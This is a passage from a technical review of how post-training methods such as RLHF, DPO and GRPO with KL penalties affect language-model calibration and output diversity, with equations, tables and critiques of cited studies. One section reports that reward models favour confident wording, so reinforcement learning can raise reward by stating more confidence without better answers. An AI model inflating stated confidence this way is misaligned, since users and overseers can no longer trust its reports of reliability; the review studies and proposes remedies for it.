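Their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the finished model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters as targets. The loss is −log of the probability given to the correct letter, so a high-confidence mistake adds much more loss than a low-confidence one. The ECE on new questions from the same benchmarks fell to between 2.39% and 6.51%. On a different science benchmark, it fell from between 8.5% and 13.3% to between 2.3% and 6.9%. The repair did little harm to the models as assistants. In comparisons with the original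 models' responses, GPT-4 chose the repaired model's response 46% to 62% of the time.

Temperature scaling, a simpler repair, sometimes did better. It divides the model's log-probabilities by one constant and renormalises, which softens every answer without changing the model's first choice. On the science benchmark, it gave a lower ECE for two of the four models, though the difference was negligible for one of them. On questions from the training benchmarks, it gave a lower error for all four models when the measurement included all the options.

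Temperature scaling cannot fully undo the distortion in the earlier example, where training added 2 to the log-odds of every preferred answer. Dividing the log-odds by 3.36 returns an answer from 94.5% to its original 70%. But an answer that started at 90% would end up at 78%, so the model would be underconfident about it.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning needs questions with known answers, and Xiao and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions. When they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the training benchmarks rose sharply, but three models had an ECE of 9% to 10%, even with an extra term that penalised miscalibration.

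### Does the damage happen before reinforcement learning?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) concluded that the cause was different: instruction tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and measured its calibration on ordinary text, Wikipedia facts and MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data usually worsened it further. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of fairly uniform examples generated by a GPT model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model had no significant further effect, even after three passes.

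If this account is right, the penalty helps preserve overconfidence that the reference model already has. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 94.5% when it is right only 70% of the time. Lowering the probability to 70% produces a divergence of 0.30 nats, more than the 0.19 nats of the original move from 70% to 94.5%.

The RLHF result may understate how much RLHF harms calibration when it updates all the weights. Zhu and colleagues ran that stage with LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Their own instruction-tuning experiments showed that LoRA limits the loss of calibration.

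Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: pretrained, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, so most of the miscalibration in this case came from preference training.

Pretraining and SFT both minimise the average of −log of the probability given to the correct continuation, so a model can lower its loss by correcting its overconfidence. In the two-answer example, the loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 70% and 0.91 at 94.5%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence, such as "lower every 94.5% to 70%", would reduce the loss. They then argue, with partial proofs, that a pretrained model will have learned such adjustments if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*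 (2025) makes a similar argument. A reward for preferred answers does not push the model to correct its overconfidence in this way.

The experiments fit the theory well. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Pretrained models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On school mathematics problems they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

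The theory does not guarantee that SFT preserves calibration, which may help to reconcile the two studies. It concerns the loss on the questions used to measure calibration, whereas SFT minimises the loss on its training examples. Repeated passes over the same examples can keep reducing the training loss while the loss on held-out text rises, as happened in InstructGPT's SFT stage. A developer therefore has to measure the SFT model's calibration before relying on a penalty to preserve it.

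*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained Llama 2 model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. But this comparison, like the one for GPT-4, doesn't include a model from an intermediate training stage.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

The calculation above assumed a reward that favoured one answer regardless of the truth. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in rewards for stated confidence. They made two copies of each response and added a high confidence score, from 7 to 10, to one and a low score, from 0 to 3, to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the reward by making the model state more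 confidence, without improving its answers.

Leng and colleagues also compared existing models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, stated confidence varied for the SFT models but was mostly high for the preference-trained models.

The effect on ECE was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and tested it on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The resulting model had lower ECE than the SFT model in 9 of the 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, most changes were small.

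Greater accuracy explains much of the improvement in calibration. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 44% to 26%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% afterwards, so it had not become better at recognising its mistakes.

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the confidence statement before scoring, then computes

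reward = s + 2(s − average score)(c − 0.5),

where s is the score of the response and c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A response that scores 1 point above the recent average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90%, while one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8. On common-sense questions answered directly, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 17.3% to 4.6% with no loss of accuracy. It still uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, so a false answer that the reward model likes will also earn more when the model states high confidence.

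Later work has identified other sources of misplaced confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The paper also notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty.

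### When a program checks the answers

RLVR removes the reward model and its biases, but rewarding correct answers can still make a model overconfident. If the model cannot tell which of the earlier two-answer questions it has got wrong, its preferred answer earns 1 point 70% of the time and the other answer earns 1 point 30% of the time. A model that chooses answers in those proportions is right only 58% of the time, so training makes it choose its preferred answer more often. With β = 0.04, at the exact optimum, the model chooses that answer almost every time. This raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 58% to 70%, but the model's confidence rises to nearly 100%.

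Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar change in practice in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics using GRPO with a KL penalty. After 240 steps, the model gave its tokens probabilities close to 100% in both correct and incorrect responses.

GRPO can make a model overconfident partly because it gives every token in a response the same credit. When the final answer is correct, training makes every step before it more probable, including steps that did not help. Zhou and colleagues also point to GRPO's limits on each update, but these restrict both increases and decreases, so they are a less convincing explanation. In their analysis, the KL penalty mainly raises the probability of tokens that have become less likely. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports a loss of calibration across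 GRPO-style algorithms, and its GRPO objective includes a KL penalty.

Step-by-step reasoning adds another difficulty because it has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The final answer's probability is therefore high whether it is right or wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that this probability varied little among responses sampled from the starting model, so reinforcement learning had few cautious responses to reinforce. GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

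### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

One repair is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. A method called RLCR uses the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out. A model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. With the ordinary reward, it would earn 0.70 whatever it stated.

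Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. If an overconfident model's correct responses tend to be more confident than its incorrect ones, an update that favours correct responses also raises average confidence, which needs to fall for the model to be better calibrated. They prove that the best update directions for accuracy and calibration are opposed in this case.

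Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. The tokens of the reasoning and answer earn a reward for correctness. The tokens of the confidence statement receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the accuracy of all eight responses to that problem and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If six of the eight are right, the target is 87.5% for a correct response and 37.5% for a wrong one.

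Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Their measure of overconfidence, PCE, includes only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probabilities | 49.0% | 31.1% | 31.2% |
| GRPO | Probabilities | 60.4% | 24.8% | 36.2% |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.6% |
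| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 13.9% | 12.8% |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

Only one of the four comparisons in the table supports the paper's claim that GRPO harms calibration. When the researchers read confidence from probabilities, PCE rose by 5 points while ECE fell by 6. When they used stated confidence, both measures fell. In further tests, GRPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-14B on all five benchmarks. As with Leng and colleagues' models, higher accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

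The PCE figures need some caution. PCE exceeds ECE in several rows, which should be impossible under the paper's formula because PCE is one part of the ECE sum. The researchers may have averaged over the overconfident groups alone. The confidence figures also seem inconsistent with their formula, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a response of about 1,000 tokens, the result would normally be tiny, but average confidence on one benchmark was 88% before training. This suggests a per-token average, which measures how predictable the wording is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

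AUROC gives clearer evidence of harm. For stated confidence, it fell from 61% to 53% after GRPO, so the model's stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. For probabilities, it fell from 80% to 75%.

DCPO greatly reduced miscalibration and was as accurate as GRPO. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is weaker. Its average accuracy was 3.9 points below GRPO's best result, but only 0.9 points below GRPO when the GRPO model also had to output its confidence. In that second comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five benchmarks. It was less accurate on the other two, which are sets of problems from AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year.

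The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a scoring rule that rewards a model most for stating the true probability, but DCPO's reward uses absolute error, which is not such a rule. If a model is right 70% of the time and cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones, the confidence targets are 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones, and the model earns the most reward by always stating 85%. DCPO's good results may depend on the model being able to tell some right responses from wrong ones.

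Among later methods, *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before reasoning as well as after it. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) removes the step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. When the stated confidences are nearly equal, this division can turn tiny differences in the calibration reward into large updates.

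### Does a stronger penalty preserve calibration?

These RLVR experiments provide little evidence about the strength of the penalty, because Ma and colleagues trained without it, setting its coefficient to zero. The models also have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results do not show how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are.

*Where to Look* (2026) did vary β. It trained a model to explore a scene until it reached a target viewpoint and then stop. The paper reports F-stop, an error measure for the decision to stop, as an indicator of calibration instead of ECE.

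| Model | Success rate | F-stop |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

The stronger penalty limited the damage but did not prevent it. The result is hard to apply to ordinary training because GRPO also made the model worse at the task it was learning. A model that fails more often may stop in the wrong place more often, even if its judgement of its own progress has not changed.

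A more direct test would be to train copies of one SFT model with several values of β, including zero, and compare their ECE and AUROC on the same questions at equal accuracy. Without equal accuracy, a weak penalty could appear to improve calibration only because the model had learned more, as happened with ECE in the experiments of Leng and Ma and their colleagues.

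## Does the training objective itself favour less varied outputs?

An overconfident model gives nearly all its probability to one answer. If the question has a single right answer, the main damage is to calibration. But many prompts have several acceptable responses, such as different proofs of a theorem or different openings for a story, and training can leave a model giving only one or a few of them, which researchers call mode collapse. Jaques and colleagues introduced the KL penalty partly to keep samples diverse. Even a model that maximised the penalised objective perfectly might not stay varied, depending on the rewards and on β. Real training can also lose variety that the perfect solution would keep.

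### Why complete collapse is never optimal

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if there are finitely many responses and the reference model gives each a nonzero probability, the penalised objective has exactly one optimum, which also gives every response a nonzero probability. This follows from the formula derived earlier, since neither the reference probability nor exp(reward/β) is zero. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

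The same paper splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π || ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ρ(y).

H(π) is the entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is 0.69 nats for a fair coin and zero when the outcome is certain. The penalty therefore rewards variety directly. Its other part rewards responses that are likely under the reference model, which pulls the policy towards that model's most common responses.

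The theorem guarantees only that each probability is above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability at the optimum. This minimum is 37% for β = 1, but only one part in 485 million for β = 0.05. A developer who sampled from a model with β = 0.05 might never see some responses, even though their probabilities are above zero.

A stronger KL penalty guarantees more protection for the reference model's outputs, including the wrong ones. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a reference model that is right 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The optimal model is right 90% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.23, but only 23% of the time when β is 1.

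### The odds between two acceptable answers

Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels the constant Z and leaves

log( π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) ) = log( ρ(A) / ρ(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β.

Suppose A and B are both correct, and the reference model gives A nine times as often as B. The table shows their odds at the optimum.

| β | A scores 0.1 higher | Equal rewards | B scores 0.1 higher |
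|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 24.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 66.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 198,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 2,400 |

At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 in A's favour makes the odds about 66 to 1, so A gets 98.5% of the two answers' combined probability. If the model gives only these two answers, the chance that ten samples never include B rises from 35% to 86%. The change produces a divergence of only 0.06 nats because removing a rare response adds little divergence, as with the medical advice considered earlier.

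When two answers earn equal rewards, β has no effect on the odds between them. Suppose A and B are both correct, and the reference model gives A 45% of the time, B 5% and wrong answers 50%. With a small β, the optimum gives A about 90% of the time and B about 10%. Both become about twice as common, so A remains nine times as likely as B. *SAGE* (2026) criticises the penalised objective for systematically neglecting rare but correct reasoning. This is fair in that the objective never raises B's probability relative to A's, but the optimum does not make B rarer either.

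### The target distribution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) based their analysis on these odds in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In their analysis, the reward, the reference model, β and the type of penalty together define a target distribution, which is the policy that maximises the objective. If that target is concentrated, better optimisation and more compute only bring the policy closer to it.

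The paper finds that common settings produce a target distribution with a single dominant region. One is a weak penalty with varied rewards. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely under the target. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where all correct answers earn the same reward but the reference model may already give one of them a much higher probability than the rest.

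The target is less varied than the reference model's own correct answers only when rewards are unequal. Equal rewards preserve any imbalance already in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues still count that as collapse, because they call a target varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability. That is a reasonable goal for discovering new solutions, but stricter than requiring the penalty to preserve existing variety.

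Adjusting β is not a general remedy, because the value that makes two responses equally likely differs from pair to pair, and no single β can balance every pair across thousands of prompts. In one simulation with 100 possible outputs, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1. The lower-scoring outputs were about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula gives the two groups equal probability at β = 0.132, and the group that was more likely under the trained policy did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

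### Why reversing the KL is not enough

Many researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL, which it describes as mode-seeking, and calls forward KL the natural solution because it covers every mode. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also criticises the field's focus on reverse KL and proposes alternatives.

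This explanation comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak to avoid putting probability in the gap, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when the approximating distribution is flexible enough to match both peaks, minimising either KL reaches the same target.

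The explanation also mixes up two comparisons. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, while training as a whole moves the policy towards the target. In the later conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the choice of penalty affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. They prove that with a forward KL penalty, the training gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum also takes a different form:

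π_fwd(y) = β ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With equal rewards, A and B still have odds of 9 to 1. The next table shows B's share when A scores 0.1 higher and there are no other responses.

| β | B's share with reverse KL | B's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

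B falls well below its original 10% in every row of the table, so forward KL does not prevent concentration. The direction of the KL still matters when the penalty is weak, because B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL does not guarantee coverage, but the practical difference between the two directions is larger in the table than their summary suggests.

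Some developers may already be using something close to forward KL unintentionally, because of how GRPO estimates its penalty. Forward KL does not always improve task performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared the two directions on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful.

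*Beyond Mode Collapse* goes further than reversing the penalty and tries to approximate the forward KL to the target distribution. Computing this exactly would require samples from the target, so the method works within each group of responses sampled for a prompt. It assigns those responses target probabilities based on their rewards and trains the policy to match them. This can stop one sampled answer from crowding out another, but it does not directly raise the probability of a correct answer that is missing from the group.

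### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the target itself becomes varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, MARA picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β( log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) ),

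while responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The added term cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the example with odds of 9 to 1 and β = 0.05, B receives a bonus of 0.05 × ln 9, or 0.11, and the optimum gives A and B equal probability.

The researchers first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. With ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, in all but one run. With MARA, it gave both numbers about equally often in many runs and still used the correct format.

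They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model. The table gives three measures of its responses: a score from a different reward model, an estimate of how many of ten responses to a prompt were meaningfully distinct, and a diversity score based on the distance between the responses' meanings. This version of MARA builds on RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Separate reward model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
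|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the score from the separate reward model, but the evidence on variety is mixed. The reverse KL version had a higher count of distinct responses than RLOO, but only by about one standard error (about 0.25). Semantic diversity fell under every method.

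On two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method, and 11% to 12% more at a stricter threshold. These gains depended on the settings. On one task at the stricter threshold, REINVENT's best setting found more molecules on average than MARA's best (1,488 compared with 1,404).

Giving all good responses equal probability is also a questionable goal for long text. Suppose two correct solutions have reference log-probabilities of −100 and −300, and differ only in that the less likely one is worded awkwardly. At β = 0.05, the awkward solution would receive a bonus of 10, which is ten times the reward for being correct. Among responses above the threshold, MARA removes the pressure towards natural wording that Ziegler and colleagues wanted from the penalty, so the reward itself has to exclude bad writing.

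A milder option is to add an entropy bonus, weighted by η, to the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target then becomes proportional to

ρ(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp( r(y)/(β+η) ).

With β and η both at 0.05 and equal rewards for A and B, the odds of A over B would be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The bonus reduces the imbalance inherited from the reference model but doesn't remove it, and it also weakens the effect of the reward.

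### When the model cannot reach the target

With right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal target is as varied among correct answers as the reference model. As β approaches zero, this target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which keeps only the reference model's correct answers. It is the closest perfect policy in Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. With no penalty, the filtered model scores the same on the objective as a policy that always gives the same correct answer. Even a very weak penalty makes the filtered model score higher.

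Dymetman argues that real models nevertheless collapse because their networks cannot represent the filtered model exactly. The choice is then between imperfect policies, and one beats another if

(its gain in accuracy) − β × (its extra divergence)

is positive. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible responses are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's proportions, with a divergence of 0.44 nats from the reference model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one response 88% of the probability, with a divergence of 1.22 nats. The objective prefers the concentrated policy whenever β is below about 0.064.

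Dymetman then trained a very small model to write three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last digits match, so there are nine correct sequences. The model chooses the third digit based only on the second, without access to the first.

| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
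| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% |

The model's limits explain only some of this loss. For the model to be right every time, the second digit must determine the other two, so a policy that is always right can use at most three sequences. A policy that gives 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions is always right, and it has a lower divergence from the reference model than a policy that gives only 000. The objective therefore scores the three-sequence policy higher at any β above zero. The final collapse to 000 must come from the training process, which did not find the best policy available to the model.

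Dymetman also trained a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when the penalty was weak. Early in training, the strong incentive to be correct pushed it towards a single answer before it could reach the varied optimum. Starting training from a solution found with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse. This suggests developers could preserve more variety by lowering β gradually, though the evidence comes only from this toy problem.

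Training a policy to match the filtered model directly can leave it with low accuracy. Reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer, so Dymetman favours forward KL or a divergence between forward and reverse KL. In the three-digit problem, the limited model that minimised forward KL was more varied but right only about 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, which Dymetman co-wrote, applies the idea to language models with a family of divergences that lets developers trade accuracy against diversity.

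How much of this carries over to large language models depends on how flexible they are. GX-Chen and colleagues treat these models as flexible enough to match a varied target. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple correctness checks, no standard language model can reproduce the filtered distribution. The results from small models demonstrate the mechanism, but not how large the effect is in a model with billions of parameters.

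### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training instead of its destination. In their simplified model, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

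rate of change of log( p(A) / p(B) ) = p(A) a(A) − p(B) a(B).

If outputs A and B are both correct, they have the same advantage, but A's advantage is multiplied by a larger probability. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though their rewards are equal.

In the earlier example, A starts at 45%, B at 5% and wrong answers, treated as a single outcome, at 50%. The odds of A over B are therefore 9 to 1 at the start, and the penalised optimum would have kept them there. Solving the equation numerically shows that they rise to about 25 to 1 by the time errors have fallen to 10%, and to about 80 to 1 when errors reach 1%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because correct answers then score barely above average.

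The theorem leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty in this simplified model, complete collapse is no longer a stable end point, and long enough training should bring the odds back to 9 to 1. But recovery can be slow, because the update that raises B's probability is multiplied by that probability, which is small. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse, but say developers have to tune it carefully.

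This account helps explain GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target distribution would have kept the starting model's odds between them. The paper reports that 1 was more likely at the start but not by how much. Almost every run dropped one number entirely. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, the target distribution cannot explain this result, but an imbalance that grows during training can.

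Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides each reward by the frequency of its answer in the sampled group. If eight responses each have a reward of 1, and six give A and two give B, the reward becomes 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. Without a KL penalty, the stable solution gives every answer a probability in proportion to its original reward, so A and B end up equally likely. In a simulation with four equally good regions on a grid, GRPO settled on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version found all four. The error relative to the ideal distribution fell by about 90%, but by only about 30% on a four-dimensional version of the grid. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same answer. If a mathematics problem has only one correct number, counting final answers would not protect different ways of reaching it.

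### Competition between reasoning strategies

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) addresses that case by studying strategies instead of final answers. It defines a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. In a sample of mathematics solutions, these groups broadly matched recognisable methods.

One theorem shows that, under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, training with GRPO or either of two variants concentrates nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy, with high probability. The theorem does not include a KL penalty. Another theorem shows that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across many problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that continued training can eventually destroy accuracy as well as variety.

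They prove that, at the optimum under a KL penalty, one strategy dominates if the gap between the two best rewards is large enough relative to β. The proof applies the earlier odds calculation to strategies, with each strategy treated as a single choice with a fixed reward.

The same reward and KL penalty can preserve two methods or nearly eliminate one, depending on how finely training can separate good solutions from bad ones. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and β = 0.05. If the policy can learn which individual solutions are correct, the optimum removes the wrong ones and uses the more accurate method about 60% of the time and the other about 40%. If the policy can change only how often it uses each method, the optimal odds are exp(0.3/0.05), or about 400 to 1, in favour of the more accurate one.

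In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy often rose and then fell abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty, so the penalty did not reliably prevent these late failures. It also made little difference to the reported accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME competition with or without the penalty, and 82.2% with it on a broader mathematics test, compared with 81.6% without. The experiments are weaker evidence that lost strategies caused the failures, because the researchers mostly tracked concentration indirectly, by measuring how similar the training updates were, and other kinds of instability can also make accuracy collapse.

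Their remedy gives the model four different solution methods for each training problem and adds a penalty when the probability of correct solutions, relative to a frozen copy of the model, rises faster for one method than for another. With this remedy, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on the same competition. Supplying the methods without the penalty left GRPO at 43.3%, so the gain did not come from the methods alone. The competition has only 30 problems, but the full remedy also scored highest in each of the other seven combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison, usually by a smaller margin.

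## How much variety do trained models lose, and at which stage?

Measurements suggest that real models often lose much of their variety before reinforcement learning begins, which is too early for a penalty towards the SFT model to protect it. How much remains depends on what counts as variety, which researchers measure in at least three ways.

### Three ways to measure variety

The most direct way to measure variety is to sample several responses to one prompt and compare them. Researchers measure variety of wording by counting the different short word sequences in the responses. For variety of meaning, they turn each response into a vector that represents its content and average the distances between the vectors. The two scores can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that on a story-writing task,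 the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between a pretrained model and its finished version, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither score measures quality, so 16 different wrong answers are rated as more varied than 16 copies of the right one.

A model can also give similar responses to different prompts. Researchers detect this by comparing one response to each of many prompts. This measure doesn't reveal when a model gives the same answer every time it gets a particular prompt, because its answers to different prompts still differ.

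The third measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its single-attempt accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but its pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

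Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k responses is correct, so a model that uses one method can score as well as a model that uses ten. On school mathematics problems, all the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested had a pass@16 of 94% to 97%, including models whose 16 responses to a problem were nearly identical in meaning. Guessing can also inflate the score. Tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@16 of 99.998%.

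### RLHF and the strength of the penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison that later studies still build on, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a KL penalty (β = 0.05) towards the SFT model. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

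For a given post, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often. Across different posts, the gap in variety between the two models was much smaller. Selecting for high reward does not by itself explain this smaller gap, because when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so.

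Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety on general instructions. They suspected their measures were at fault, because the measures suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer responses.

Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with several values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty reduced the variety of summaries for each post and generally made the summaries worse. If the penalty protected variety, a larger β should have restored some of it.

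Variety cannot keep falling as β grows, because the exact optimum approaches the SFT model, which was the more varied of the two. Either the values in the sweep were too small for that to matter, or training stopped far from the optimum. The sweep covers one model and one task, so it does not establish that strong penalties generally reduce variety, but it is a good reason not to assume that raising β will increase variety.

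### A mistaken diagnosis

RLHF already had a reputation for narrowing outputs, and part of that reputation rested on an error. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 behaved. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly preferred 97, whereas an older pretrained model spread its probability fairly evenly. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more common, hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they quickly turned into nonsense.

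The post's original title attributed the behaviour to RLHF. Janus later added a correction, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. In a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a reader cites OpenAI's description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had challenged the assumption that RLHF was responsible.

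The correction does not completely rule out RLHF as a cause. The top-rated outputs came mostly from models that OpenAI had already trained further, and another commenter pointed out that SFT on those outputs could have reproduced patterns from an RLHF model among them.

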